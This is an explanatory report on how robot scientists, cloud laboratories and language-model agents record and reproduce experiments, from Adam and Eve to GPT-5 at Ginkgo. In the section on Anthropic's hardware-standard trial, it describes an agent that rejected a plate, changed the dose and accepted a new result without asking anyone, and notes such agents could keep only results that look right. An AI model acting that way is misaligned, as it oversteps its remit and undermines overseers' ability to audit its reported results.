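Adam's software produced 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. Twelve of the hypotheses had no earlier evidence and passed the usual statistical threshold, a probability below 0.05 that chance alone would do as well. In separate manual experiments, the team tested the proteins of only three of the proposed genes, all candidates for encoding 2-aminoadipate transaminase. History of Information's *Robot Scientist becomes the First Machine to Discover New Scientific Knowledge* quotes a broader claim from the press release, that these experiments had confirmed Adam's hypotheses as "both novel and correct".

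In those tests, the researchers purified each protein, mixed it with the raw materials of the reaction and checked for the product. All three proteins catalyzed the reaction. This is more direct evidence than Adam had, because Adam inferred the enzyme's presence from the growth of whole cells. The researchers also bred yeast strains missing two of the three genes. Losing one of the pairs was lethal, which would make sense if either gene can compensate for the loss of the other. Even so, the researchers write in the supplement only that YER152C "probably" encodes the enzyme, and they acknowledge that KEGG, a public gene database, already listed another of the three genes, YGL202W, as encoding it.

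When King's group searched the literature, they found good existing evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. The group counted the six as positive controls, which seems fair because the software had reached known answers without being given them.

Adam's software proposed that the gene BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase, which was probably wrong despite strong statistical evidence. All eleven metabolites expected to affect the mutant did so, and the probability of doing as well by chance was below 0.0001. But biologists already had strong evidence that BCY1 helps to regulate other enzymes, and this alone may explain the mutant's odd growth. Adam's model did not include regulation, so its software could not generate this alternative explanation. The hypothesis about the gene MEU1, which the literature supports,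 missed the significance threshold with a probability of 0.14. Adam's records for the two genes are equally complete, so people needed to know the literature to see which conclusion to doubt.

Critics of Adam have mostly questioned how much the machine contributed. King's group raised this objection themselves, citing the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's view that a computing machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. They conceded that Adam's knowledge was "of a modest kind" but thought it more than trivial, because biochemists had studied 2-aminoadipate transaminase since the 1950s without settling which genes encode it. Strickland (2009), in *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*, quotes King telling New Scientist that the work "would be publishable". A more recent survey, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), notes that people had engineered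 Adam's model, tests, search space and hardware in advance. That is accurate and limits the claim to originality, but it doesn't affect whether the three genes encode the enzyme. This advance engineering also helps explain why the record could be so thorough, because every hypothesis Adam could form fitted one sentence with two blanks.

### Eve and 74 claims about breast cancer

King's second robot scientist, Eve, was built for early drug discovery. King describes its work as more about searching efficiently through many compounds than weighing rival explanations. In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) used Eve's robots to check what other scientists had published, so the hypotheses came from the literature and Eve's software did not choose any experiments.

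The team collected 12,260 open-access papers on breast cancer. Text-mining software looked for trigger words such as "inhibits" and extracted about 35,925 statements that a drug changes the activity of a gene. The researchers kept only statements about genes that appear in two computer models of breast cancer, and about easily bought compounds that were either cancer treatments or common dietary supplements. This left 74 statements, such as the claim that curcumin, a compound from turmeric, lowers the activity of a certain gene. These statements are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for cancer research as a whole.

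Two teams tested the statements months apart in the same laboratory, with slightly different protocols. Each used two standard breast cancer cell lines, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231. They exposed the cells to a drug for 24 hours, broke them open and measured how much RNA, the working copy of a gene, the cells had made. They judged the results with a sign test, which counts only how many replicates went up and how many went down. If a drug does nothing, the probability that all six replicates move in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent, so six out of six counts as significant.

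Roper and colleagues gave their outcome categories narrower meanings than the words usually carry:

| Category | What had to happen | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | One team saw a significant change in one cell line, in either direction | 43 |
| Reproducible | The change had the published direction, in the cell line the original paper used | 6 |
| Minor robustness | The original paper used MCF7, and the published change appeared in MDA-MB-231 | 4 |
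| Major robustness | The original paper used neither line, and the published change appeared in one of them | 12 |

The reported figure of 22 is the sum of the last three rows, but it counts one statement twice, so 21 different statements held up in the published direction. For twelve of the 43 statements called "repeatable", Eve's result was the opposite of what human readers found in the original paper. "Repeatable" here means that the drug had a consistent effect in Eve's tests, not that the published claim was confirmed.

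Some of these results must also be due to chance. With two teams and two cell lines, each statement had up to four opportunities to pass, or up to 296 in all. At a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone could produce as many as fifteen significant changes, about half of them in the published direction. Agreement between the teams would be good evidence against chance, but both teams found a significant change in the same cell line for only two statements.

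One claim was that the cancer drug vorinostat lowers the activity of CCND1, a gene involved in cell division. Both teams saw this in both cell lines, and Roper and colleagues consider it perhaps their best-supported result. The other claim was that the chemotherapy drug etoposide raises the activity of p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. Both teams found a fall in both cell lines, but the original paper made a different claim, about a variant form of the gene's product, so these consistent results do not refute it.

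### What a failed repeat shows

For 31 of the 74 statements, neither team found a significant change. Roper and colleagues make clear that this does not prove the statements false. Cell lines evolve, so two laboratories' MCF7 cells may differ considerably. The original protocol may have differed in some way that mattered, or Eve's result may be wrong. Many of the original papers measured protein where Eve measured RNA, and the two don't always rise and fall together. The text mining may also have misread some papers. When Roper's team checked the 43 repeatable statements against the original papers, human readers could not find four of them in the text, and a fifth had its direction reversed. The team reported no such check on the other 31, so a few of those may never have been published claims.

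A failed repeat shows only that the effect was not clear under the conditions tested, with that number of replicates, which is useful to anyone who planned to rely on the effect in the same cells. A significant effect in the opposite direction is more informative than no clear effect. Resveratrol, a plant compound sold as a supplement, lowered the activity of the tumour-suppressing gene PTEN in both of Eve's cell lines, although the original paper reported an increase in MCF7. Roper and colleagues say this raises questions about the claim's reproducibility but does not invalidate the original observation.

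Wrongly rejecting a true claim also does harm. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that recommends which ideas should go on to clinical trials. They think it currently recommends many findings that don't reproduce, but judging it properly would also require knowing how it treats real effects.

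When an attempt to repeat an experiment fails, that attempt needs its own record. The drug companies Amgen and Bayer caused alarm when they reported that they could reproduce only 11 per cent and about 25 per cent, respectively, of important cancer findings. As *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* points out, neither company released its methods or data, or even said which findings it had tried, so nobody could tell whether the originals or the repeats were at fault. Roper and colleagues documented their work better. They list every statement with an identifier for its source paper and give each team's significance values for the 43 repeatable ones, though other scientists must ask them for the data and code.

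They estimate that robots could test the remaining statements in five years for about $10 million, or $278 each. A well-known project that repeated cancer studies by hand cost $52,574 per completed paper, but it reproduced each paper's main results and corresponded with the original authors, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. The cheaper robot tests could still be worth running first, if people use them to decide which claims to check by hand.

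### A language model joins the yeast work

King's group, now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has since added a language model. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) report a system that produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, though the language model did not generate them, and tested a handful, partly on Eve's equipment.

They came from inductive logic programming, a method that finds general rules in a collection of logical facts. The researchers assembled about 60,000 facts about yeast, and the software found 735 patterns in them. It then used regression to link the patterns to measured amounts of amino acids in thousands of yeast strains. One resulting rule, in plain words, is that strains which tolerate lithium poorly tend to contain less of the amino acid arginine. This suggests an experiment, which is to feed yeast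 extra arginine and see whether it copes better with lithium. (It didn't.)

The system then used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. One agent explained the hypothesis and drafted several plans, a second picked the best plan, and a third turned it into a machine-readable file. Software checked the file against the original hypothesis, and if the file failed, the agent redid it up to three times. A person reviewed every plan for safety. People also prepared stock solutions, sometimes carried plates between machines, and moved scripts and data between computers that had no network connection.

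Brunnsåker and colleagues assessed nine hypotheses. They tested seven from the original list with new experiments and judged an eighth from the list using data already in the database. The ninth was a follow-up. For each, they checked whether the nutrient built up inside the cells as expected, whether it changed the yeast's resistance to stress in the predicted direction, and whether a different nutrient, used as a control, failed to do the same. Resistance changed as predicted for three of the nine hypotheses. Only the hypothesis that arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast passed all three checks.

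Tests of several failed predictions still revealed effects that may be new to science. For example, lysine protected yeast from very concentrated sugar, although the rule had predicted the reverse. These are real observations and could be valuable, but they don't count as correct predictions. Nine cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and three correct predictions out of nine give little reason to trust the more than 1,900 untested hypotheses.

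Brunnsåker and colleagues present the result of the follow-up hypothesis as a first. After an experiment with formic acid, which is toxic to yeast, software ranked the substances in the cells by how well they predicted growth. The highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock was aminoadipate, the molecule that gives Adam's enzyme its name. Adding it partly rescued yeast from formic acid, with growth about 7 per cent higher for each millimole per litre. The effect was statistically significant, but aminoadipate is itself highly toxic to yeast, and the researchers warn that combining two strong poisons may distort the measurement. The amount of aminoadipate inside the cells also changed in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The rescue may well be real, but the proposed reason for it remains unsupported. No other laboratory has yet reported repeating the result.

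### Does the logic survive a language model?

Logic still generates the hypotheses in the 2026 system, so a reader can largely trace how it reached its results. The lithium prediction can be traced to a written rule, the rule to facts in public databases, and the experiment to individual growth curves. The group stores all of this in a graph database, a descendant of Adam's tree, along with every question put to the language model and every answer. These records could help resolve a discrepancy in the article. In the main text, the aminoadipate idea comes from the experiment with glutamate and formic acid, but in a note to the results table it comes from one with glutamine and acetic acid. This is probably a writing error, and the database should show which experiment the idea came from.

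The language model's part is less transparent. The database shows what GPT-4o received and wrote, but not why it chose one plan over another. Whether a model's stated reasons can fill that gap is a separate problem. The automatic checks matter here because the model made logical mistakes. When the group tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, the model confused increases with decreases and misread how the conditions fitted together. An earlier version of the work, *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, credits the logical framework with reducing such models' tendency to invent things. That is plausible, but all nine hypotheses went through the framework, so their results can't show how much it helped.

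If a language model had instead proposed YER152C as the missing gene, everything below the hypothesis in Adam's tree would be the same, including the 349 readings in replicate 1, and so would the test with purified protein. The source of a hypothesis doesn't affect whether it is true. But above the hypothesis, the record would contain a prompt and a reply, which might be different on a second run, instead of a rat gene and a similarity search that anyone can run again.

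It would also be harder to tell whether a language model had discovered anything. King's group could count six rediscoveries as positive controls because they could check that the answers were missing from Adam's database. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, usually undisclosed, which might have included the answer in a paper or in KEGG. The model could therefore have inferred a correct reply or reproduced it from training, and a complete log of the conversation would look the same in both cases.

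## Commercial cloud laboratories: what the customer and the operator can each see

King's group owned Adam and Eve, so a team member who doubted a reading could go and look at the machine. Customers of a commercial cloud laboratory rent machines in a building they may never enter. The operator holds the samples and receives every command, but may not know what the experiment is for.

Emerald Cloud Lab, a company in California, is the main example here because Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has a near copy of its laboratory. MacDonald's *Building the World's First University Cloud Lab* describes the plan for this "carbon copy", with nearly 200 types of instrument. The university expected research there to begin in late summer or autumn 2023, and Strada's *Revolutionizing Research Through Automation at the CMU Cloud Lab* describes the university as now home to the first academic cloud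 laboratory.

### From the customer's code to the returned data

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes a typical order. The customer creates a profile with personal details, an affiliation and a means of payment, and then plans the experiment in the operator's software. At Emerald, customers do this with commands in the company's Symbolic Lab Language.

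Suppose a customer wants to know the protein concentration of 24 samples. She names the samples and the type of measurement, and leaves most other settings blank. According to Emerald's account in the trade magazine Drug Discovery Trends, an expert system (software built on specialists' rules) fills the blanks with default values and flags anything that would stop the method from running. The customer mails her samples or uses materials the operator stocks, and the machines run the experiment. Many operators show the data in near real time and let the customer make changes during the run. At the end she downloads the results, and the operator may ship products back to her.

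Our customer wrote only two lines, so the software used its default volumes, mixing and waiting times. Anyone who checks the result later needs to know those values, and a later version of the software might use different ones. Her two lines are therefore not a complete record of the method, and she needs the full list of settings the laboratory used.

Emerald Cloud Lab says it automatically collects all data and steps that are "scientifically and operationally relevant". The table compares the company's public description with what a sceptical reader might want.

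| Record | Does Emerald claim to keep it? | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol steps and instrument data | Yes | Whether the liquid moved as commanded |
| Full history of each sample | Yes | Whether the tube held the right liquid when it arrived |
| Instrument calibrations and performance tests | Yes | Whether the instrument drifted after its last test |
| Readings from sensors in the building | Yes | Anything that no sensor measures |
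| Photographs, weights and volumes of samples | As options, in its command documentation | What happened between measurements |
| Reagent lot numbers | Not by name, though the sample history may include them | Whether the lot was good |
| Deviations, such as a dropped plate or a restarted run | Not by name | Events that nobody noticed or reported |

This would be a far better record than most laboratories keep by hand, but Emerald decides what counts as relevant. For instance, few people would have thought to record the vibration of incubator shelves before somebody noticed that it affects cells.

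### What the customer cannot inspect

Emerald's laboratory still needs people. The Guardian Weekly's *Rack to the Future* describes staff who unwrap samples that arrive by post, lift large containers of liquid and work with the few instruments that can't be automated. Most of these workers used to work for Amazon. Emerald first hired scientists and technicians, but they had too little to do and felt stifled.

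Workers without laboratory habits of their own may follow written instructions more exactly, which would help repeatability, but they are less likely to notice that a sample looks wrong. Each manual step also interrupts the automatic record. If a worker scans a tube and then a shelf, the log records two scans, and the customer has to trust that the tube went onto the shelf.

Maintenance is similarly hard for customers to see. A customer might learn that a pump passed its performance test on Monday without learning that an engineer replaced a valve on Tuesday. The operator's programs also depend on software from the instrument makers, who rarely publish how it works. Brockmann and colleagues conclude that cloud laboratories can't yet replace in-person monitoring, which allows more frequent quality checks and earlier diagnosis of mistakes.

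Customers share the laboratory, so a video of the whole robot deck that would help one customer find a blocked pipette tip might also show another customer's plates and labels. The operator therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold some of the best evidence of how an experiment was run, unless it films each order separately.

Some scientists consider it unacceptable not to see an experiment in person. Rebecca Doerge, who championed the cloud laboratory at Carnegie Mellon when she was dean of science there, recalled colleagues saying, "If I don't see it with my own eyes, it doesn't exist". The Softnews article that quotes her also reports that other researchers worry about data from laboratories they have never visited.

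A customer can reduce her need to trust the operator by hiding controls among her samples. Suppose four of the 24 tubes contain protein at concentrations that only she knows, each chosen at random from five possible levels. An operator who invented the results would have a 1 in 625 chance of guessing all four levels. Hidden controls are much less likely to detect occasional faults. If 5 per cent of wells go wrong at random, the chance that at least one of the four controls is affected is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. Using 20 controls raises this to 64 per cent, but nearly half of the plate's occupied wells are then controls.

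### Who is operating, and what happens when a laboratory changes

Counts of cloud laboratories vary because the term has no agreed definition, as Brockmann and colleagues point out. They report that the first appeared in the United States and Britain, followed by China, Canada and Singapore. Their examples include Arctoris, which runs experiments for drug developers, and Automata, which sells an automation platform to other laboratories.

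New operators are still arriving. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened a cloud laboratory with more than 70 instruments in March. In July, Boston University (2026) announced $20 million from the US National Science Foundation to help create a national network. According to WSB-TV's *Georgia Tech to lead $18.1M AI-powered national research lab* (2026), Georgia Tech received $18.1 million for a materials and manufacturing laboratory, and the planned network has 20 sites. Both awards are for building laboratories, so they are not yet evidence of results.

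An operator can also change its business. The Taipei Times (2022) described Emerald and Strateos as the first laboratories where, in theory, anyone with a laptop and a credit card could "pay and play". By 2024, Bose was describing Strateos as a developer of in-house platforms for private drug companies. A scientist whose published method relied on public access to such a laboratory could not assume that readers would be able to use it.

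Under Part 58, the US regulation on Good Laboratory Practice, a testing laboratory that goes out of business must transfer a study's raw data, documents and specimens to the archives of the company that commissioned it. Most cloud-laboratory research falls outside that rule, so the contract determines what happens to the records. A prudent customer would download the raw files, the full protocol and the calibration records after each run. Emerald describes its records as a network that links each result to its samples and instruments, and a folder of separate files may not preserve those links. A digital signature would let a later reader check that the files came from the operator unaltered, but the reader would still need software that could open them.

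The ability to repeat an experiment is harder to preserve than its data. If the platform disappeared, code in Symbolic Lab Language would still be readable as a description, but probably no machine elsewhere could run it without translation. Replacing equipment causes a smaller version of the same problem. Ginkgo, for instance, is retiring its traditional benches and moving its research services to an autonomous laboratory in Boston. The usual precaution is a bridging study, in which the laboratory runs the same samples on the old and new equipment before removing the old.

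### Does the same code give the same result?

Emerald claims it can rerun any past protocol "identically with fresh samples on demand". It blames irreproducible science mainly on ambiguous written methods and compares its command language to the instruction set of a microprocessor, which runs a supported program the same way each time.

The comparison with computing holds for the instructions. Code can specify a mixing speed that a written method would leave out, and two laboratories with the same analysis software would at least count cells in the same way. But a processor restores every signal to a clean 0 or 1 at each step, which removes small electrical errors, whereas nothing similar corrects errors in handling liquids. If each step in a chain of ten dilutions leaves the solution 2 per cent too strong, the final solution is 22 per cent too strong (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). "Fresh samples" may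 also contain cells that have changed since the first run. In the first round of the five-centre drug study, the centres' results disagreed widely even though they had identical written instructions.

Emerald's description of its reproducibility includes no measurements from its own laboratory. The Amgen and Bayer reports it cites may be evidence that biology has a reproducibility problem, but they can't show that Emerald has solved it.

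The Pittsburgh laboratory makes a good test possible. Researchers could divide one batch of material between the two sites, run the same code on several days at each, and separate the sources of variation:

total variance = variance between sites + variance between days + variance between wells

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard deviations are 10 per cent between sites, 4 per cent between days and 3 per cent between wells. A customer who uses one site for ten days, with ten wells a day, gets an average that seems accurate to √(4²/10 + 3²/100), or 1.3 per cent. The true uncertainty is about 10 per cent, because extra runs at one site can show that its results are repeatable but reveal almost nothing about whether another site would reproduce them.

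DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to addressing how well two automated sites agree when they run the same code in its Synergistic Discovery and Design programme. Brockmann and colleagues cite a $9.5 million DARPA award in 2018 to Ginkgo and Transcriptic, a cloud-laboratory company that later became part of Strateos. The programme's better-known publications concern software for planning experiments and combining their data, and a public figure for agreement between sites is hard to find. The CMU Robotics Institute (2026) announced in August that the US Department of Energy would fund tools to let autonomous laboratories work together as one system.

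### Shared calibration

Two instruments can give different readings for the same sample. The best large comparisons between laboratories that address this basic problem come from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living organisms.

Many biologists measure the activity of a gene by linking it to a protein that glows. A plate reader reports the brightness in arbitrary units that depend on its lamp, detector and settings. The remedy is to measure a calibrant, a stable material with a known value, on every instrument. In this invented example, both laboratories use the dye fluorescein:

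| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for 1 micromole of fluorescein per litre | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Reading for the bacteria | 8,000 | 2,100 |
| Bacteria, in fluorescein units | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The raw readings for the bacteria differ almost fourfold, but the calibrated values differ by 5 per cent.

Beal and colleagues (2018), in *Quantification of bacterial fluorescence using independent calibrants*, reported an iGEM test of this idea at 92 institutions. Each measured bacteria that carried one of three engineered pieces of DNA, along with positive and negative controls. Calibration narrowed the 95 per cent confidence intervals by up to 600-fold compared with the common shortcut of dividing every reading by that of a control. It also made the controls more useful, because a control far outside its expected range in absolute units showed that a team had probably made a mistake.

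Biologists usually estimate the number of bacteria in a liquid from its cloudiness, and this reading also varies between instruments. In a larger study, *Robust estimation of bacterial cell count from optical density* (2020), Beal and colleagues compared three ways to calibrate it across 244 laboratories, using eight strains of *E. coli*. The methods were counting the colonies that grew from diluted samples, taking a single reading of a silica suspension, and measuring a series of dilutions containing known numbers of silica beads roughly the size of bacteria. The beads worked best, with 95.5 per cent of the calibration points within a factor of 1.2 of the expected value. When the researchers combined the cell count with the fluorescein calibration, plate readers agreed on brightness per cell with flow cytometers, which measure cells one at a time, to within a factor of 1.07 on average.

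The factor of 1.2 describes how well instruments measured beads. It doesn't mean that 244 laboratories obtained the same biological result to within 20 per cent. If bacteria grow faster in one building, calibration will accurately show the difference but won't remove it. Still, a cloud laboratory could cheaply run a calibrant on every plate, which would let customers compare results across sites and after a change of instrument.

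### Shared languages for instruments

Instruments from different makers rarely communicate with one another, so laboratories have developed common languages for them. The choice of language affects what the record can include.

Transcriptic created Autoprotocol, which describes an experiment as a structured text file. The file lists the containers, then the instructions in order, such as moving 5 µL into well H7 or keeping the plate at 37 °C for an hour. Anyone can read it, and software can check its form, but it describes only the intended experiment.

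SiLA 2 is a standard for communicating with individual instruments. Each instrument publishes the commands it accepts and the values it can report, so a control program can send a command, follow its progress and receive any errors. Without the standard, these exchanges might stay inside the manufacturer's software. But a SiLA connection can't supply a pressure curve if the pipetting robot has no pressure sensor or its maker chose not to expose the readings.

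Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, opened a trial of its Model Hardware Standard on 27 August 2026. Anthropic describes a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device, with simple commands such as "read" a temperature or "set" it. The driver also holds plain-language notes about the device, such as the weight of a robot arm. From these it generates a reference file for AI agents that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. The agent can issue commands one at a time or write a script that later runs without it. A script is easier to check than an agent's moment-to-moment choices because another person can read it and run it again.

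noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a software company's commentary on the trial, notes that SiLA 2 has existed since 2018 and that its developers still maintain it. In noze's view, what Anthropic adds is a device description written for a language model to read. Mint, relaying a report in Nature, draws a similar contrast.

Early users mostly report saving time. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers connected a pipetting robot, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras in about eight hours, instead of the several weeks a vendor usually takes. They also set up six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but none of the six involved a liquid that failed to move, and even if they were a random sample of faults, a system that misses 39 per cent of faults would block all six about one time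 in twenty.

The researchers then measured responses to a range of doses. The top concentration, 200 micrograms per millilitre, was too high for the instrument, and the curve fitted the data poorly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration, ran a new plate and accepted the result without asking anyone. A competent scientist might well do the same, but an agent that is allowed to reject one run and accept the next could, over many experiments, keep only the results that look right. The record should therefore include the rejected plate's data and the rule for rejecting it. Anthropic's announcement does not mention an audit trail.

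The drug company Genentech found that when bubbles in a protein solution caused pipetting errors, the agent, Claude, kept retrying in the same well, which made more bubbles. Researchers had to explain that the fault was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well. Cristian Ponce, who heads the automation company Tetsuwan Scientific, told Nature that pipetting robots need very specific instructions on details like a liquid's viscosity and how fast to draw it up.

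Tetsuwan has gathered measurements of this kind from 9,143 dispenses of four liquids. Its software predicted pipetting precision better than the manufacturer's specification did in 31 of 45 runs. According to noze, the probability of doing this well by chance is about 0.001. A plain two-sided sign test on 31 out of 45 gives about 0.016, so noze's calculation may leave out ties or use another method. The software probably does predict precision better than the specification, but readers need the full results to tell.

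All these accounts come from partners Anthropic admitted to the trial. At the end of August, noze could find no public text of the standard, no test of whether a driver complies with it and no written security model. Anthropic says it will release the standard openly, along with findings from the trial.

### What the operator knows about the customer

An operator sees the account, the commands and the materials, but can often infer little about the experiment's purpose from them. For example, a request to measure protein in 24 tubes could come from a vaccine project or a student exercise. If an AI agent writes the orders, the account name may not identify who chose the experiment.

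People who study biological weapons worry about cloud laboratories. RAND, a US research organisation, published a study of them in April 2025. Its *Terrorism Risk Management* page describes the study as an overview of 15 cloud laboratories and a discussion of how the technology could help bad actors develop or spread chemical or biological weapons. A study of this type identifies a possible danger but doesn't measure how likely it is.

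Brockmann and colleagues think a cloud laboratory would probably help a weapons effort only with development and testing. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still face major obstacles, including materials, practical know-how and production, and they consider it highly unlikely that military-scale production in a cloud laboratory could escape notice. They still consider current customer screening limited. Softnews reports that operators say they work only with trusted partners, which differs from the 2022 description of "pay and play".

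Export law covers part of the problem. When the customer and laboratory are in different countries, it may require a licence to send certain samples, software or technical data in either direction. Brockmann and colleagues expect that most research results from a cloud laboratory could fall under an exemption for basic science, but someone has to examine each case to decide, and many young companies have little experience of doing this.

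In the United States, the most developed screening rules concern synthetic DNA and RNA. Under a federal framework summarised by the Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University, suppliers should check the identity of every customer. If an order contains a "sequence of concern", they must also verify that the individual and the institution are legitimate. The Center notes that the framework covers cloud laboratories, but it does so because they make and distribute genetic material. A laboratory that only runs measurements on customers' samples therefore seems to fall outside it. In May 2025 a presidential order called for the framework to be revised or replaced.

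Several proposals would go further:

- The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, a bill in the US Congress, would make screening compulsory for suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article, supports the bill and argues that screening technology must improve as well.
- GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* also asks suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators can trace a threat to its source. DJ Kleinbaum, Emerald's co-founder, appears among the signatories in a copy titled *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.
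- Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three tiers of customer checks modelled on the rules that banks follow against money laundering. Their plan covers AI tools for designing proteins. Cloud laboratories could adapt it, though they would also have to consider physical samples.
- A hackathon prototype by Gault examines whole protocols, including ones in Emerald's format and a format like Autoprotocol. It applies ten fixed checks, can add a language model's review, and puts doubtful orders in a queue for a person. With eight example protocols, it demonstrates the idea but gives no reliable error rate.

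Suppose, again with invented figures, that a laboratory receives 10,000 orders a year, one of which deserves investigation, and that its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers would then face about 100 false alarms for each order of concern. They would need enough information to clear the harmless orders quickly, which conflicts with keeping orders confidential.

A drug company may regard the structure of its new compound as its most valuable secret. The company might agree to an identity check but refuse to explain an experiment to an operator that also serves its competitors. The operator could have software inspect every order and let people open only the flagged ones. SecureDNA, a free screening service for DNA orders, compares encrypted sequences with its list of hazards without reading the sequences themselves. A whole experiment is harder to screen this way because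 its purpose may depend on materials and context that no list contains.

Confidentiality also affects how long operators keep records. Investigators would like them to keep orders for years, but a customer may want the operator to delete everything once the data arrive. If the operator deletes its copy, anyone who later doubts a published result must rely on the version the customer chose to keep. The contract could prevent this by setting how long the operator keeps its copy, who may open it and whether the customer must be told when someone does.

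## GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks: checking a claim built on 36,000 reactions

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the language model GPT-5 had used Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper way of making protein. GPT-5 chose the recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to choose the next recipes. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the ingredients of the best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published alternative. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work. But because OpenAI, the customer, and Ginkgo, the operator, wrote the article together, it describes the laboratory in unusual detail, and readers can check much of the claim with arithmetic.

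### Protein without living cells

Cells make a protein by copying a gene into RNA and reading the RNA to join amino acids in the right order. Cell-free protein synthesis does this outside a living cell. Scientists grow bacteria, break them open and keep the liquid, called lysate, which still contains the machinery for both steps. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with reagents: amino acids, nucleotides (the building blocks of RNA), salts, an energy source and a buffer that keeps the acidity steady.

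The protein in this study was superfolder green fluorescent protein, an engineered jellyfish protein that glows green, so a plate reader can estimate from the brightness how much each well has made. The goal was to lower one number:

cost per gram = cost of ingredients per litre ÷ grams of protein per litre

A recipe can therefore do better by using cheaper ingredients or by making more protein from the same ones. The cost does not include robots, plates or staff.

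The benchmark came from the laboratory of the bioengineer Michael Jewett. In *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) tested 1,231 recipes, which they chose with statistical software and their own expertise. Their best recipe has 12 reagents and makes about 2.4 grams of protein per litre in small tubes. They aimed to reduce only the cost of the reagents, and got it down to $60 per gram of protein. Lysate and DNA then made up more than 90 per cent of the total cost, so Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 try to reduce the total.

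### From one plate to the next

Each cycle of the experiment went as follows:

1. GPT-5 wrote a file describing a 384-well plate, with the volume of every reagent in every recipe.
2. A schema checked the file. Ginkgo's staff had written it with Pydantic, a software library for checking data. It tested the plate layout, the number of copies, the places reserved for controls, and whether each reagent was in stock and within its permitted volume.
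3. The team chose which valid designs to run. It asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed, because some failed the check.
4. Ginkgo's code turned each design into a run on Catalyst, the company's control software. Staff wrote all the Catalyst protocols, so GPT-5 chose what went into the wells but not how the robots moved.
5. The robots filled the plate, kept it at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours, and measured its brightness.
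6. Software converted brightness into grams per litre and returned the results to GPT-5, which wrote a notebook entry and designed more plates.

Each well held 20 µL, made up of 5 µL of lysate, 2 µL of DNA solution, 2 µL of a standard buffer and 11 µL whose contents GPT-5 chose. The sample recipe in the project's public code, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, lists 16 reagents and water in volumes that add up to exactly 11 µL.

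The work took six months and had six rounds, numbered from 0:

| Step | Plates | Different recipes | How the team selected designs | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Score from another language model | GPT-5 started with no data; staff reformulated some stock solutions |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Same | GPT-5 received the Step 0 results |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Same | GPT-5 could use some reagents it had asked for |
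| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | No score | New DNA and lysate; GPT-5 gained a computer, the internet, the benchmark paper and more data |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No score | Much the same as Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Score for reasoning, against experts' criteria | New scoring |

### The checks on each plate

Each plate held 78 recipes in four copies, which filled 312 wells. Three columns held purified green protein at 15 known concentrations, in triplicate. The brightness of these standards gave a curve for converting the other readings into grams per litre. Each plate also had positive and negative controls.

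Before incubation, a plate reader measured each plate to confirm that it contained the standards and the lysate. This is useful evidence of execution, and few of the laboratories described so far report a similar check for every plate. It would probably detect a dispenser that had run out of lysate, but not a well that had missed its 100 nanolitres of a colourless reagent, which is the equivalent of the blocked tip. The laboratory also logged liquid-handling errors, but GPT-5 did not receive them until Step 3.

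In the earlier rounds, GPT-5 received only the protein yields, which could mislead it. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20, and others had only 6 hours, with shaking. Without the actual times, GPT-5 could not tell whether a recipe did well because of its ingredients or its incubation. From Step 3 on, it also received the actual incubation times, raw brightness readings, control results and reagent lot numbers.

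Copies of the same recipe also gave different yields. The usual measure of this spread is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. Four copies that yield 0.10, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.26 grams per litre, for example, have a coefficient of 40 per cent. In its first notebook entries, GPT-5 criticized values above 40 per cent, and Ginkgo's staff found and fixed physical causes. They diluted potassium glutamate, magnesium glutamate and a solvent so that the dispenser could transfer them more accurately. To stop solids from forming in the stock solutions, they switched to a maltodextrin (a starch-like sugar) with shorter chains and made the tyrosine solution more alkaline. They tested the new solutions by hand. Afterwards the median plate had a coefficient of 17 per cent, and nine in ten of the plates initially screened were below 30 per cent.

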